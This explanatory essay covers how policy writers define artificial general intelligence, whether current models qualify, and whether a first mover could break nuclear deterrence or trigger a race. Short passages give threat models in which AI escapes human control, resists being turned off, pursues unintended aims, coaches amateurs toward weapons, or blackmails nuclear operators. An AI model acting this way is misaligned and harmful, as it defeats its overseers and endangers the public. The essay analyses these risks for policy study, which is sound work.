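# Artificial general intelligence and its implications for global stability, peace and sustainable development

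## What policy documents mean by artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive or economically valuable tasks at least as well as people do. The science journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, traces the term to a small group of researchers who still aimed to build thinking machines in the 1990s, when most of their field had given up. Governments, United Nations bodies and research institutes now write about AGI as a force in world politics. Some expect it to upset the balance between nuclear powers, or even to start a war, while others think it could help leaders avoid one. Writers on development are also divided over whether AGI might end poverty or let a few countries and companies pull further ahead of everyone else.

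In May 2025, an expert panel described both the potential benefits and the risks of AGI. The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of former Assembly presidents, had convened the panel under Jerome Glenn, head of a futures research group called the Millennium Project. According to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), the panel thought AGI could emerge within the decade. It could then speed up science and help countries reach the UN's development goals, but people might also lose control of it. In a passage reproduced by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, the panel's report also warned that if AGI stays with a few nations, corporations or elite groups, it could entrench their economic dominance and increase geopolitical instability. Glenn's *Artificial General Intelligence*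 (2026), a set of slides for the same council, repeats the report's warning that conflicts over AGI could escalate into warfare.

Each of these claims could be true of one kind of machine and false of another, which is why the definitions matter.

### The definitions in use

The UN panel defined AGI as AI systems that match or surpass human intelligence across a broad range of tasks. Jim Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, used nearly the same words before a US Senate subcommittee. Mitre works at RAND, an American research organisation that has written much of the policy literature on AGI. The wording suits diplomacy because it sets no numerical threshold. It is also hard to apply, since it does not specify how many tasks make a "broad range" or whether the human is a typical adult or a leading specialist.

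*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the human team checked, describes a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and others for scoring AI against a well-educated adult. The proposal uses ten cognitive domains from the psychology of intelligence testing, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with the largest gaps in areas such as long-term memory.

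Other definitions are based on work. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". RAND's definition, from Sarma and colleagues, is similar but covers systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, across many domains. It doesn't require autonomy, and matching human performance is enough. A system that did excellent work under constant human direction could therefore be AGI for RAND and not for OpenAI. Neither definition specifies what counts as "most", or whether physical work such as plumbing and nursing is included. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, addresses the question of physical work by referring to a "digital-only" AGI and taking no position on robots. Brundage's essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International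 Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection in which each contributor could choose a definition. Most of their definitions shared four elements: valuable tasks, human-level or better performance, general scope and some degree of autonomy.

Even OpenAI has used more than one definition. Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. The choice of definition has had financial consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft keeps certain rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and that since October 2025 an independent expert panel must verify any such declaration. In *The Myth of AGI*, the critics Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that definitions vary mainly to suit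 the economic arrangements of those who claim to be building AGI, and that the term refers to no particular imminent technology. The Microsoft contract shows that this incentive is real, but a claim about AGI can still be meaningful if it states which definition it uses.

Surveys of AI researchers add two more terms. Sarma and colleagues give two definitions of "high-level machine intelligence": machines that outperform humans at every task, and machines that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. A machine as good as the average accountant, driver and nurse could meet the second definition but fall far short of the first. "Full automation of labor" means machines can take over every occupation. In one 2023 survey, the median forecast for full automation was 69 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap in one place to the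 time economic deployment takes and in another to the framing of the question. Framing probably explains much of it, because a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably also do every job.

Another term is "transformative AI", which the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky defined by its effects, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. If AGI is defined this way, the claim that it will transform the economy is true by definition.

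### Superintelligence, and proposals to split the term

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in almost every cognitive domain. Policy documents often don't distinguish it from AGI. Mitre's definition covers "human-level or superhuman-level intelligence", and Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, groups the two as "advanced AI". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text) were general but barely articulate. The distinction between AGI and superintelligence matters particularly for security arguments. A machine equal to a good military analyst gives a state more analysts, but finding every hidden missile submarine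 would take a much more capable machine, if any machine could do it.

The usual link between the two is an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Better systems would do better research, which would produce still better systems. Sarma and colleagues call this ability recursive self-improvement and list it as a separate definition of AGI, with the threshold set at automating all or nearly all AI research and development.

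Glenn turns the sequence into three grades of AGI. "Early AGI" equals or surpasses people in diverse cognitive tasks, "mid AGI" rewrites its own code and improves itself, and "later AGI" is the transition to a superintelligence beyond human control. Three terms are clearer than one, but these definitions assume that early AGI leads to the later kinds and that a superintelligence must escape human control, both of which need evidence.

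Antonio Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, divides the term by owner and purpose instead. "Low AGI" is a public-facing product that companies sell and regulators oversee. "High AGI" is a state's secret asset for defence, intelligence and survival. Max borrows the pair from international relations, where "high politics" concerns security and "low politics" concerns trade and technical cooperation. Max predicts that the two could diverge. Governments might agree on safety standards for commercial systems while competing in secret over military ones, much as the European Union and Russia kept trading energy during a deep political crisis.

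That prediction is useful because it gives a reason not to read cooperation on chatbots as a sign of military restraint. The division between high and low AGI is less firm. Max accepts that commercial techniques reach state programmes through recruitment, reverse engineering and espionage, and that politicians can move a system from one category to the other by treating it as a security threat, for example with export controls. High and low AGI may thus be the same model under two different contracts, and the labels don't indicate how capable either one is.

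### Capability, deployment and transformation

Much of the remaining confusion is about timing. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. The first is capability, when a system can first do a given task, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when people have built that ability into widely used products or ways of working. The third is societal transformation, which begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become measurable on a significant scale.

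In their example, a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both can be right, because the computer scientist is forecasting capability and the economist is forecasting transformation. AGI could exist in 2030 without yet having changed the labour market.

How long the stages take is an empirical matter. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but that figure measures people trying a product, not factories or health ministries reorganising themselves around one. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might shorten the gaps between stages by helping with its own deployment, a possibility for which electricity offers no precedent.

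AGI might also affect security and development at different stages. A government could use a new cyberweapon in secret as soon as one laboratory had the capability, but farmers in a poor country would gain nothing until somebody deployed a useful system where they live. Officials seem to reason differently depending on which stage they have in mind. In RAND exercises held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they believed they had.

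### Does AGI already exist?

In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. According to Johnson, who wrote the university's account of the article, they take general intelligence to mean breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with depth in each. They argue that it doesn't require a humanlike mind, and that it doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything or superhuman ability, because no individual person has these. They also argue that it doesn't require a body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and nobody doubted his intelligence.

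Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers, as one might for a person. The lowest tier is ordinary literacy and conversation. At this level, another San Diego team had found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time in a Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a human by text. The next tier is expert performance, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve. They argue that the leading models meet the lower two tiers, and that we don't require more than this of people.

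Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that this confuses good test results with intelligence. The older definitions stressed reliable performance in new situations, whereas developers can train a model towards a known test. They cite an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. This is good evidence that a model can match people's scores but judge differently, which would matter if a government used it to assess an ambiguous military warning.

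Later results have weakened other parts of the reply. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's mathematical results as fast recombination of known techniques on sometimes obscure problems. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI had published that month a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. AI has also improved in unfamiliar settings. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects results for GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released the same month. On ARC-AGI-3, which places an AI in unknown environments without instructions, so that it must work out the goal itself, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent when the software preserved its reasoning between steps. It used fewer actions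 than the median human on 96 percent of levels. The gap between the two scores shows how much performance still depends on the software around the model. The organisation that runs the test cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

In *AI and the human mind*, the pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects on other grounds, arguing that we know a language model works by statistically predicting the next piece of text, so we don't need to invoke intelligence to explain its output. To establish AGI, Vannacci would want behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain. It is hard to see how any engineered machine could pass this test, since engineers always know the mechanism in this sense, and a complete neuroscience would disqualify people too. The objection also matters little for international security, because a cyberattack does the same damage whether or not the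 system carrying it out understands anything.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a narrower complaint, which seems right, that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. They may well have shown that current models have general intelligence in an everyday sense, but that doesn't show that the models meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, or any other definition based on work. The AI industry has been no more careful. When Astra appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither specified a definition or a test.

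Astra's other results are uneven. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary computer use, and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. Benchmark designers choose difficult tasks, so these scores understate how much routine office work such a system can do. Even so, the results fit the economic definitions less well than the cognitive ones.

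| Definition | Does AI qualify in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Matches people across a broad range of cognitive tasks (UN panel) | Yes, on most readings. A critic can still say no by asking for humanlike reliability or memory. |
| Outperforms people, with high autonomy, at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | No. Much paid work is physical, and AI agents still fail many longer computer tasks. |
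| Carries out most professions as well as a typical person (weaker survey wording) | Arguable for desk jobs, no for manual ones. |
| Outperforms people at every task, or can take over every occupation (stronger survey wordings) | No. |
| Automates nearly all AI research | In part. OpenAI called a February 2026 model "instrumental in creating itself", but people still direct the work. |
| Transforms the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution | No. Growth has not accelerated tenfold. |

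The Navier–Stokes result also illustrates RAND's stages. According to OpenAI, as relayed by AGI Society, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The capability existed while no outside mathematician or foreign government could use the internal model.

### Stability, peace and sustainable development

In this literature, "stability" usually concerns conflict between states, as Kreps and colleagues note in their edited collection, although AGI could also unsettle economies and institutions without causing a war. Strategic stability is a narrower term for a condition in which no major power has a strong incentive to attack first or to escalate in a crisis. It rests largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. A state that is sure it can retaliate has little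 reason to launch its weapons early, and its rival has little reason to attack it. AGI could damage strategic stability by threatening retaliatory forces, or merely if a government believes that it soon will.

Stability of this kind can coexist with a great deal of misery and repression. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung called the absence of war negative peace. He distinguished it from positive peace, in which people are also free of the injustice and deprivation that harm them even when there is no fighting. If AGI let a government watch and predict its citizens so closely that rebellion became impossible, it would strengthen negative peace but ruin positive peace.

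Sustainable development means meeting people's present needs without reducing later generations' ability to meet theirs. To put this idea into practice, UN members adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) in 2015, with 169 targets for 2030. The goals cover poverty, hunger, health, climate, inequality and peaceful institutions, among other issues. The 2030 deadline leaves little time for AGI to contribute as the UN panel hopes. An AGI that emerged late in this decade would have to start transforming societies almost immediately to make much difference to the 2030 targets, although it could still matter for the same aims afterwards.

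### Five security claims

The most widely used list of AGI's possible effects on international security comes from Mitre, who based the Senate testimony on a paper written with a RAND colleague, Joel Predd. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Elsewhere, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd call the threshold for AGI "potentially unknowable", and some of their five problems could arise before anyone crosses it.

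1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give its first owner a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim cannot strike back in kind. Capability in a single laboratory could be enough, provided that rivals had no time to catch up or adapt.

2. Systemic shifts. AGI might change what makes a state powerful, for instance by favouring forces that hide over forces that search, or large numbers of weapons over precise ones. This claim is about deployment. Mitre cites historical research which found that adopting a military technology well matters more than inventing it first, and that finding, if it holds for AGI, weakens the case for wonder weapons.

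3. Empowered nonexperts. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that talks an amateur through the making of a dangerous weapon. Mitre grants that knowing how to build such a weapon is different from building it. A system could give this kind of help without being general at all, and Sarma and colleagues accordingly warn that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI under any definition.

4. Artificial entities. AGI might gain enough autonomy to count as an actor on the world stage, pursue aims its makers never intended and resist attempts to turn it off. The claim depends on autonomy, which OpenAI's definition includes and RAND's leaves out.

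5. Instability. The pursuit of AGI might itself bring states closer to war, through arms build-ups or an attack on a rival who seems about to succeed. Mitre argues that perceptions of AGI's feasibility, and of the advantage it would confer, could become as critical as the technology. This danger could therefore materialise even if nobody ever built AGI.

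## Whether the first state to build AGI could dominate the others

The first two problems on Mitre's list, wonder weapons and systemic shifts, are versions of the idea that the state which reaches AGI first could use its lead to dominate its rivals. If so, a country that came second could lose its independence, and almost any risk might seem worth taking to come first. But a government that wrongly believes this could take those risks for very little gain.

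### The argument for a decisive advantage

"Decisive strategic advantage" is the usual term for a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let its owner take control of the world. It comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length *Situational Awareness*. His argument has four steps.

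1. One country reaches AGI slightly before the others. By AGI Aschenbrenner means AI that can take over remote jobs completely, and *Summary of Situational Awareness* gives the expected date as about 2027.
2. The country puts its AGI to work on AI research, which produces superintelligence about a year later.
3. The gap widens, because the leader's research is now speeding up faster than its rivals' research.
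4. Superintelligence accelerates the rest of science and technology. According to AI Law Wiki, Aschenbrenner thinks it could compress a century of discoveries into a decade, so that a lead of even a few months could be militarily overwhelming.

Aschenbrenner illustrates the result with the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with precision weapons drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in about 100 hours of ground fighting.

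The argument depends mostly on the third step, since a small lead doesn't normally grow by itself. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), estimates that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. This figure is the product of yearly gains of 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from spending and 3 times from algorithms, rounded down. A rival on the same path but six months behind would always have about a third of the leader's effective compute, so the leader's advantage would be large but constant.

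Self-improving AI could change this by making growth hyperbolic, which means that the growth rate itself rises as capability rises. In the simplest case, capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. With m months left before T, the leader is 1 + 6/m times as capable as a rival six months behind. That makes it twice as capable with six months to go and seven times as capable with one month to go, even though the delay between them stays the same. Real growth can't become infinite, and Genewein and colleagues note that frictions usually slow it long before the formula breaks down, bending the curve into an S. Nobody knows when that would happen in AI research, but if the curve flattens early, the rival catches up.

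Hardware is one thing likely to slow the leading state down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this by comparing the compute AGI needs with the compute that physical infrastructure could supply on the date when AGI would arrive if software were the only constraint. If the supply is eight times what AGI needs, infrastructure stays ahead throughout. If it is twice the need, capacity runs short between AGI and superintelligence and lengthens the transition. If it is only three-quarters of the need, the shortage delays both. These ratios are assumptions, so the model can't predict how long the transition would take, but it shows how a country with the best software might still have to wait for power stations and data centres, which would give its rivals time.

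Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in the argument. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, noted that he was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis, and a course page from Aalborg University later put the fund at more than $1.5 billion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also objects to his plan for what the United States should do after it wins. Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to spend part of its lead on safety and to oversee an international safety regime. The paper replies that this assumes China would not attack first, and that the United States could then either intimidate the Chinese government or disarm and overthrow it with acceptable losses. Because China has nuclear weapons, the assumption that the United States could disarm and overthrow its government with acceptable losses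 needs a separate argument.

### Sudden weapons and slow growth in power

To make a state dominant, a wonder weapon would have to work against an opponent that can retaliate with nuclear missiles. A state could also become dominant through slow growth in power, without any single breakthrough, but its lead would have to last until its economy and armed forces outclassed everyone else's.

The first state's advantage would depend largely on how AI improves as developers add computing power. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) contrast gradual improvement with abrupt jumps and add a middle case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas such as cybersecurity. They use military planning to show how a jump could occur. Some moves look attractive until a planner thinks far enough ahead to see that they are traps. If a trap becomes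 visible only at the tenth step, a system that plans ten steps ahead avoids it but one that plans nine does not, so a modest difference in computing power could decide the outcome. They mention the reorganisation of supply lines as a classic example, but do not estimate how often such thresholds decide real campaigns.

### Nuclear deterrence as the test of a wonder weapon

The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to undo the effects of nuclear weapons, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence, so that the argument applies to all of them.

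Before nuclear weapons, a state's ability to resist invasion depended on the size of its armed forces, and so largely on its economy. A nuclear state can destroy an invader's cities even while losing on the battlefield, so Fearon thinks economic size no longer decides who can invade whom. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The huge American advantage in warheads hasn't stopped North Korea's weapons programme. Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side wins, and conflict after them to an auction, in which states bid by running the risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger opponent.

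To escape this situation, the leader in AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon tests the possibilities in a series of imagined threats and responses.

The first threat is that AGI could break into the systems a government uses to command its nuclear forces. Fearon suggests air-gapping these systems, or physically disconnecting them from outside networks. But AGI might then brainwash or blackmail the people who run them, or even the country's leaders. Fearon admits having no answer to that, and adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

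Fearon doubts that AGI could engineer a perfect missile defence, because hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably and an attacker can surround them with cheap decoys. Even if the defence worked, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them against Russian airfields. Fearon also seems sceptical that AGI could detect every such attempt.

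These responses are persuasive partly because most of them use technology that already exists. The air gap seems the weakest. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached machines that were not connected to the internet. Fearon also accepts that parts of a nuclear command system must communicate by radio, and suggests protecting them with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government before they worked again.

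### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

A more concrete worry is that AI could find a state's nuclear weapons. Second-strike capability rests largely on submarines that are hard to detect and missile launchers that keep moving. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) quotes the analyst James Johnson, who argues that AI could make hunting for mobile nuclear forces "faster, cheaper, and more effective than before". AI could combine radar, satellite and electronic data, learn how launchers usually disperse, and direct swarms of drones to search for them. According to Rendall and colleagues, Aschenbrenner is among those who think superintelligence could locate and destroy both the submarines and the launchers.

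Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times faster. The field would then make a century's worth of progress at the old rate by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines is first deployed. As one route to this, they suggest that AI might help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make them practical to use at sea. Superconductors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes. Nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough. The tenfold speed-up is also an assumption, and the example covers only progress in detecting submarines. Faster research would presumably also help designers make quieter submarines and better decoys.

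Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, offers a deeper objection in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which Lin reviews. He argues that more sensors and faster computers won't remove the uncertainty of war, for two reasons. First, data can be wrong. A sensor may be faulty or an enemy may have planted false information, and no amount of data can establish with certainty which data to ignore. The second reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. Many different arrangements of enemy forces could fit the same sensor readings. More readings rule out some of them, but each reading has to be checked against the others, and the work can grow faster than anyone can add computers, so a correct map of enemy launchers could take too long to compute to be useful.

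Lin points out two gaps in the complexity argument. It applies to the worst possible battlefield, and ordinary ones may be much easier. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and can need far less computing. An earlier paper, *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), also accepts that much of AI consists of practical shortcuts through problems that are intractable in the worst case, but notes that these shortcuts have limits too.

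Both gaps matter less for a disarming strike than for ordinary warfare. A navy that locates nine out of ten enemy submarines has an excellent approximate answer, but the tenth submarine could still destroy several of the attacker's cities. The defender can also push the attacker towards the worst case by adding decoys and moving unpredictably. Geist expects AI to be especially useful for this kind of deception. Karadeniz (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, calls Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines" one of the book's most inventive.

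States have responded to threats of this kind before. Lin notes that missile operators responded to missile defences by putting several warheads on each missile, and that air forces responded to radar by jamming it and flying low. A defender can test countermeasures against its own forces, which it knows better than the attacker does. Fearon mentions Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia seems to have developed partly because of American missile defence. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them.

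The attacker's hardest problem may be knowing whether the plan would work. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of steps by sensors, missiles, software and people, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If it had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, they would all succeed only 37 percent of the time. Backup systems would improve the odds of success, but Fearon doesn't see how even AGI could estimate those odds reliably.

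The countermeasures take time, so the wonder-weapon argument is strongest before they are in place. Fearon accepts that AGI could improve a first strike against forces that have not yet adapted, and that rushing to restore deterrence would also be dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that states with less confidence in their ability to retaliate are more likely to build AI into their forces in dangerous ways. Fear of a wonder weapon could also provoke an attack, even if such a weapon were impossible.

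### Limits on any intelligence

Some of these obstacles may apply to any machine, however intelligent. Fearon thinks discussing policy becomes pointless if people can assume AGI has any power that physics allows, and he proposes several limits. AGI won't make anything travel faster than light. If a general chooses between routes of attack by tossing a coin in private, AGI can't know the choice before the order goes out, because the information doesn't exist outside the room. It also couldn't predict whether the United States and China will be at war in a particular year, because too many small events affect the outcome and most of them leave no data. It could offer probabilities, but wars between nuclear powers are so rare that nobody could check whether they were accurate.

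Organisations impose another limit. Fearon imagines an AGI with a brilliant design for drone swarms, but people would still have to build factories, rewrite procedures and settle thousands of disputes between offices that have different goals and hide what they know. Intelligence can't remove all these conflicts, since economists have proved that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. Robots and automated factories might shorten the process, but they would also have to be built and tested.

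Geist and Alvin Moon propose a preliminary framework for finding such limits in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, which RAND published in 2025. Fearon describes it as covering the laws of physics and computational complexity. The physical limits are more secure. Faster-than-light travel would overturn well-tested physics, whereas many results about hard computing problems rest on conjectures. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026 AI systems produced candidate refutations of one such conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve certain basic logic problems must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A correct refutation would show only that the time can grow more slowly, which needn't make it practical to find every submarine in an ocean. But the candidate refutations are a reason to doubt Geist's claim, as Fearon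 reports it, that computer science lets us be certain that AGI could not carry out a disarming strike.

Rendall and colleagues object to setting limits in advance on what a superintelligence could do. When Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that we can't yet conceive of, they answer that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People once had no idea that viruses existed, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They think people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

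This is a good reason not to treat the probability as zero, but a much weaker reason to expect dominance. A government planning a first strike needs confidence that it will succeed, and being unable to rule out success doesn't provide that confidence. The gorilla comparison also omits that the weaker side here already has weapons that can destroy cities. The reply is stronger against Fearon's assumption that AGI won't be able to control people's minds. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and others, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. Winning arguments is very different from controlling the officers of a missile force, but persuasion is the area where Fearon offers no countermeasure.

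### How long a lead would last

The slower route to dominance requires a state to keep its lead for years while turning it into wealth and military strength, but it does not require a perfect strike.

In December 2026 the strongest public models are American, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and only some months behind. A country with enough computing power can therefore use a system close to the frontier without having trained one. This comparison leaves out some of the best models, which companies keep private, as OpenAI did with the system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A gap of some months is also consistent with Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which a lead of that length becomes decisive once AI takes over AI research, but it is little evidence of whether that would happen.

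Theft could close the gap faster. A trained model is a file of numbers, so a spy who copies it gets the results of the training without paying for it. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Aschenbrenner also worries about espionage and wants American laboratories to tighten their security. Rivals might also rediscover what they can't steal. Pruet and colleagues give the example of public-key cryptography, the basis of secure communication online. British intelligence discovered it and kept it secret for years, until outside researchers found it independently. An AI that was good at mathematics could rediscover other technical secrets.

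Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task also falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Followers could then do cheaply whatever the leader can do now. But Genewein and colleagues note that falling costs help followers less in contests such as cyber defence, where each side needs the best system available at the time.

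Chips are harder to copy than software, so a state that stole the leader's model but had a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many copies. Pruet and colleagues consider the importance of such a gap one of the main open questions, and ask whether a country with ten times its rival's AI computing would make scientific discoveries decisively faster. Small groups could reach important capabilities if these need little computing, but only the United States and perhaps China could do so if they need far more than anyone has yet bought.

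The United States uses export controls to try to preserve this advantage. For a time, Chinese laboratories could get around them by using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That would lengthen the lead considerably, but it is one company's worst-case forecast, and the rule is only weeks old. Rendall and colleagues point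 out that Washington has also repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

### Turning AGI into national power

The first state to build AGI would still have to turn its research lead into an industrial and military lead. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, examines this step. The report assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, without predicting when it will arrive, and relies on what it calls "informed speculation" based on the history of US-China competition and international relations.

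The report identifies five ways in which AGI could shift the balance between the two countries:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, which could cost the leader its advantage
- political effects that follow from the others

It then considers the choices governments would face in four phases: while both countries are pursuing AGI, when one is about to reach it, when only one has it, and when both do. CNAS warns that these phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe when AGI arrives.

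CNAS's main finding is that AGI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant. The system would have to do specific, valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which might sometimes prove unworkable. CNAS also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but is not the central goal in China's AI community, whereas it is in Silicon Valley. China might therefore get more out of a weaker system by adopting it more widely. One recommendation is that the United States should prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first, which makes sense only if the second country could still recover. The method can identify such possibilities but can't measure how likely they are.

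Pruet and colleagues reach a similar view of adoption from interviews with senior experts and leaders, including former US officials, heads of national laboratories and OpenAI's chief economist. The interviews covered AI's effects on deterrence, on the resources behind national power and on governments' understanding of their rivals. Many interviewees saw adoption as the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared armed forces that can't absorb AI to someone who is offered a feast but whose "jaw is wired shut". None of the interviewees was confident of predicting the outcome.

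The paper concludes that AI's effects are currently too uncertain to guide policy, and that this uncertainty may be creating a false stability in which governments put off costly preparations. It says AI companies should help reduce the uncertainty, and suggests measuring each country's capacity to run AI and how fast it could mobilise that capacity in an emergency. All four authors are from OpenAI, which sells AI and is spending heavily on computing capacity. The company would benefit if governments came to regard compute as a source of national power and AI laboratories as essential advisers. This is a reason to be cautious about the paper's priorities, though its admission that nobody knows whether AI will be decisive does little to promote the company.

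Even a lasting lead would affect some countries more than others. If Fearon is right, an AGI-driven economic boom would not let the leader conquer a nuclear-armed state such as North Korea, let alone China or the United States. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, and some of the rest have no nuclear-armed ally. Fearon expects AGI to improve targeting and cyberattacks, which could help its first users seize territory from states without nuclear weapons, much as Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh. Once several states had AGI, Fearon would expect it to help defenders more than attackers, who have to expose themselves to cross open ground. The security of a country without nuclear protection would therefore depend heavily on whether it or its allies could put AGI to use before a hostile neighbour did.

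## Why rival states might race to AGI, and when they could hold back

A government with no wish to dominate anyone might still try to reach AGI first because it feared what a rival would do with the same lead. The rival could see this effort as a threat and speed up too. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. Robert Jervis set out its logic in a 1978 article, and Sarah Kreps applies that logic to AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. States that can't tell whether a rival's new capability is for defence or attack tend to assume it is for attack.

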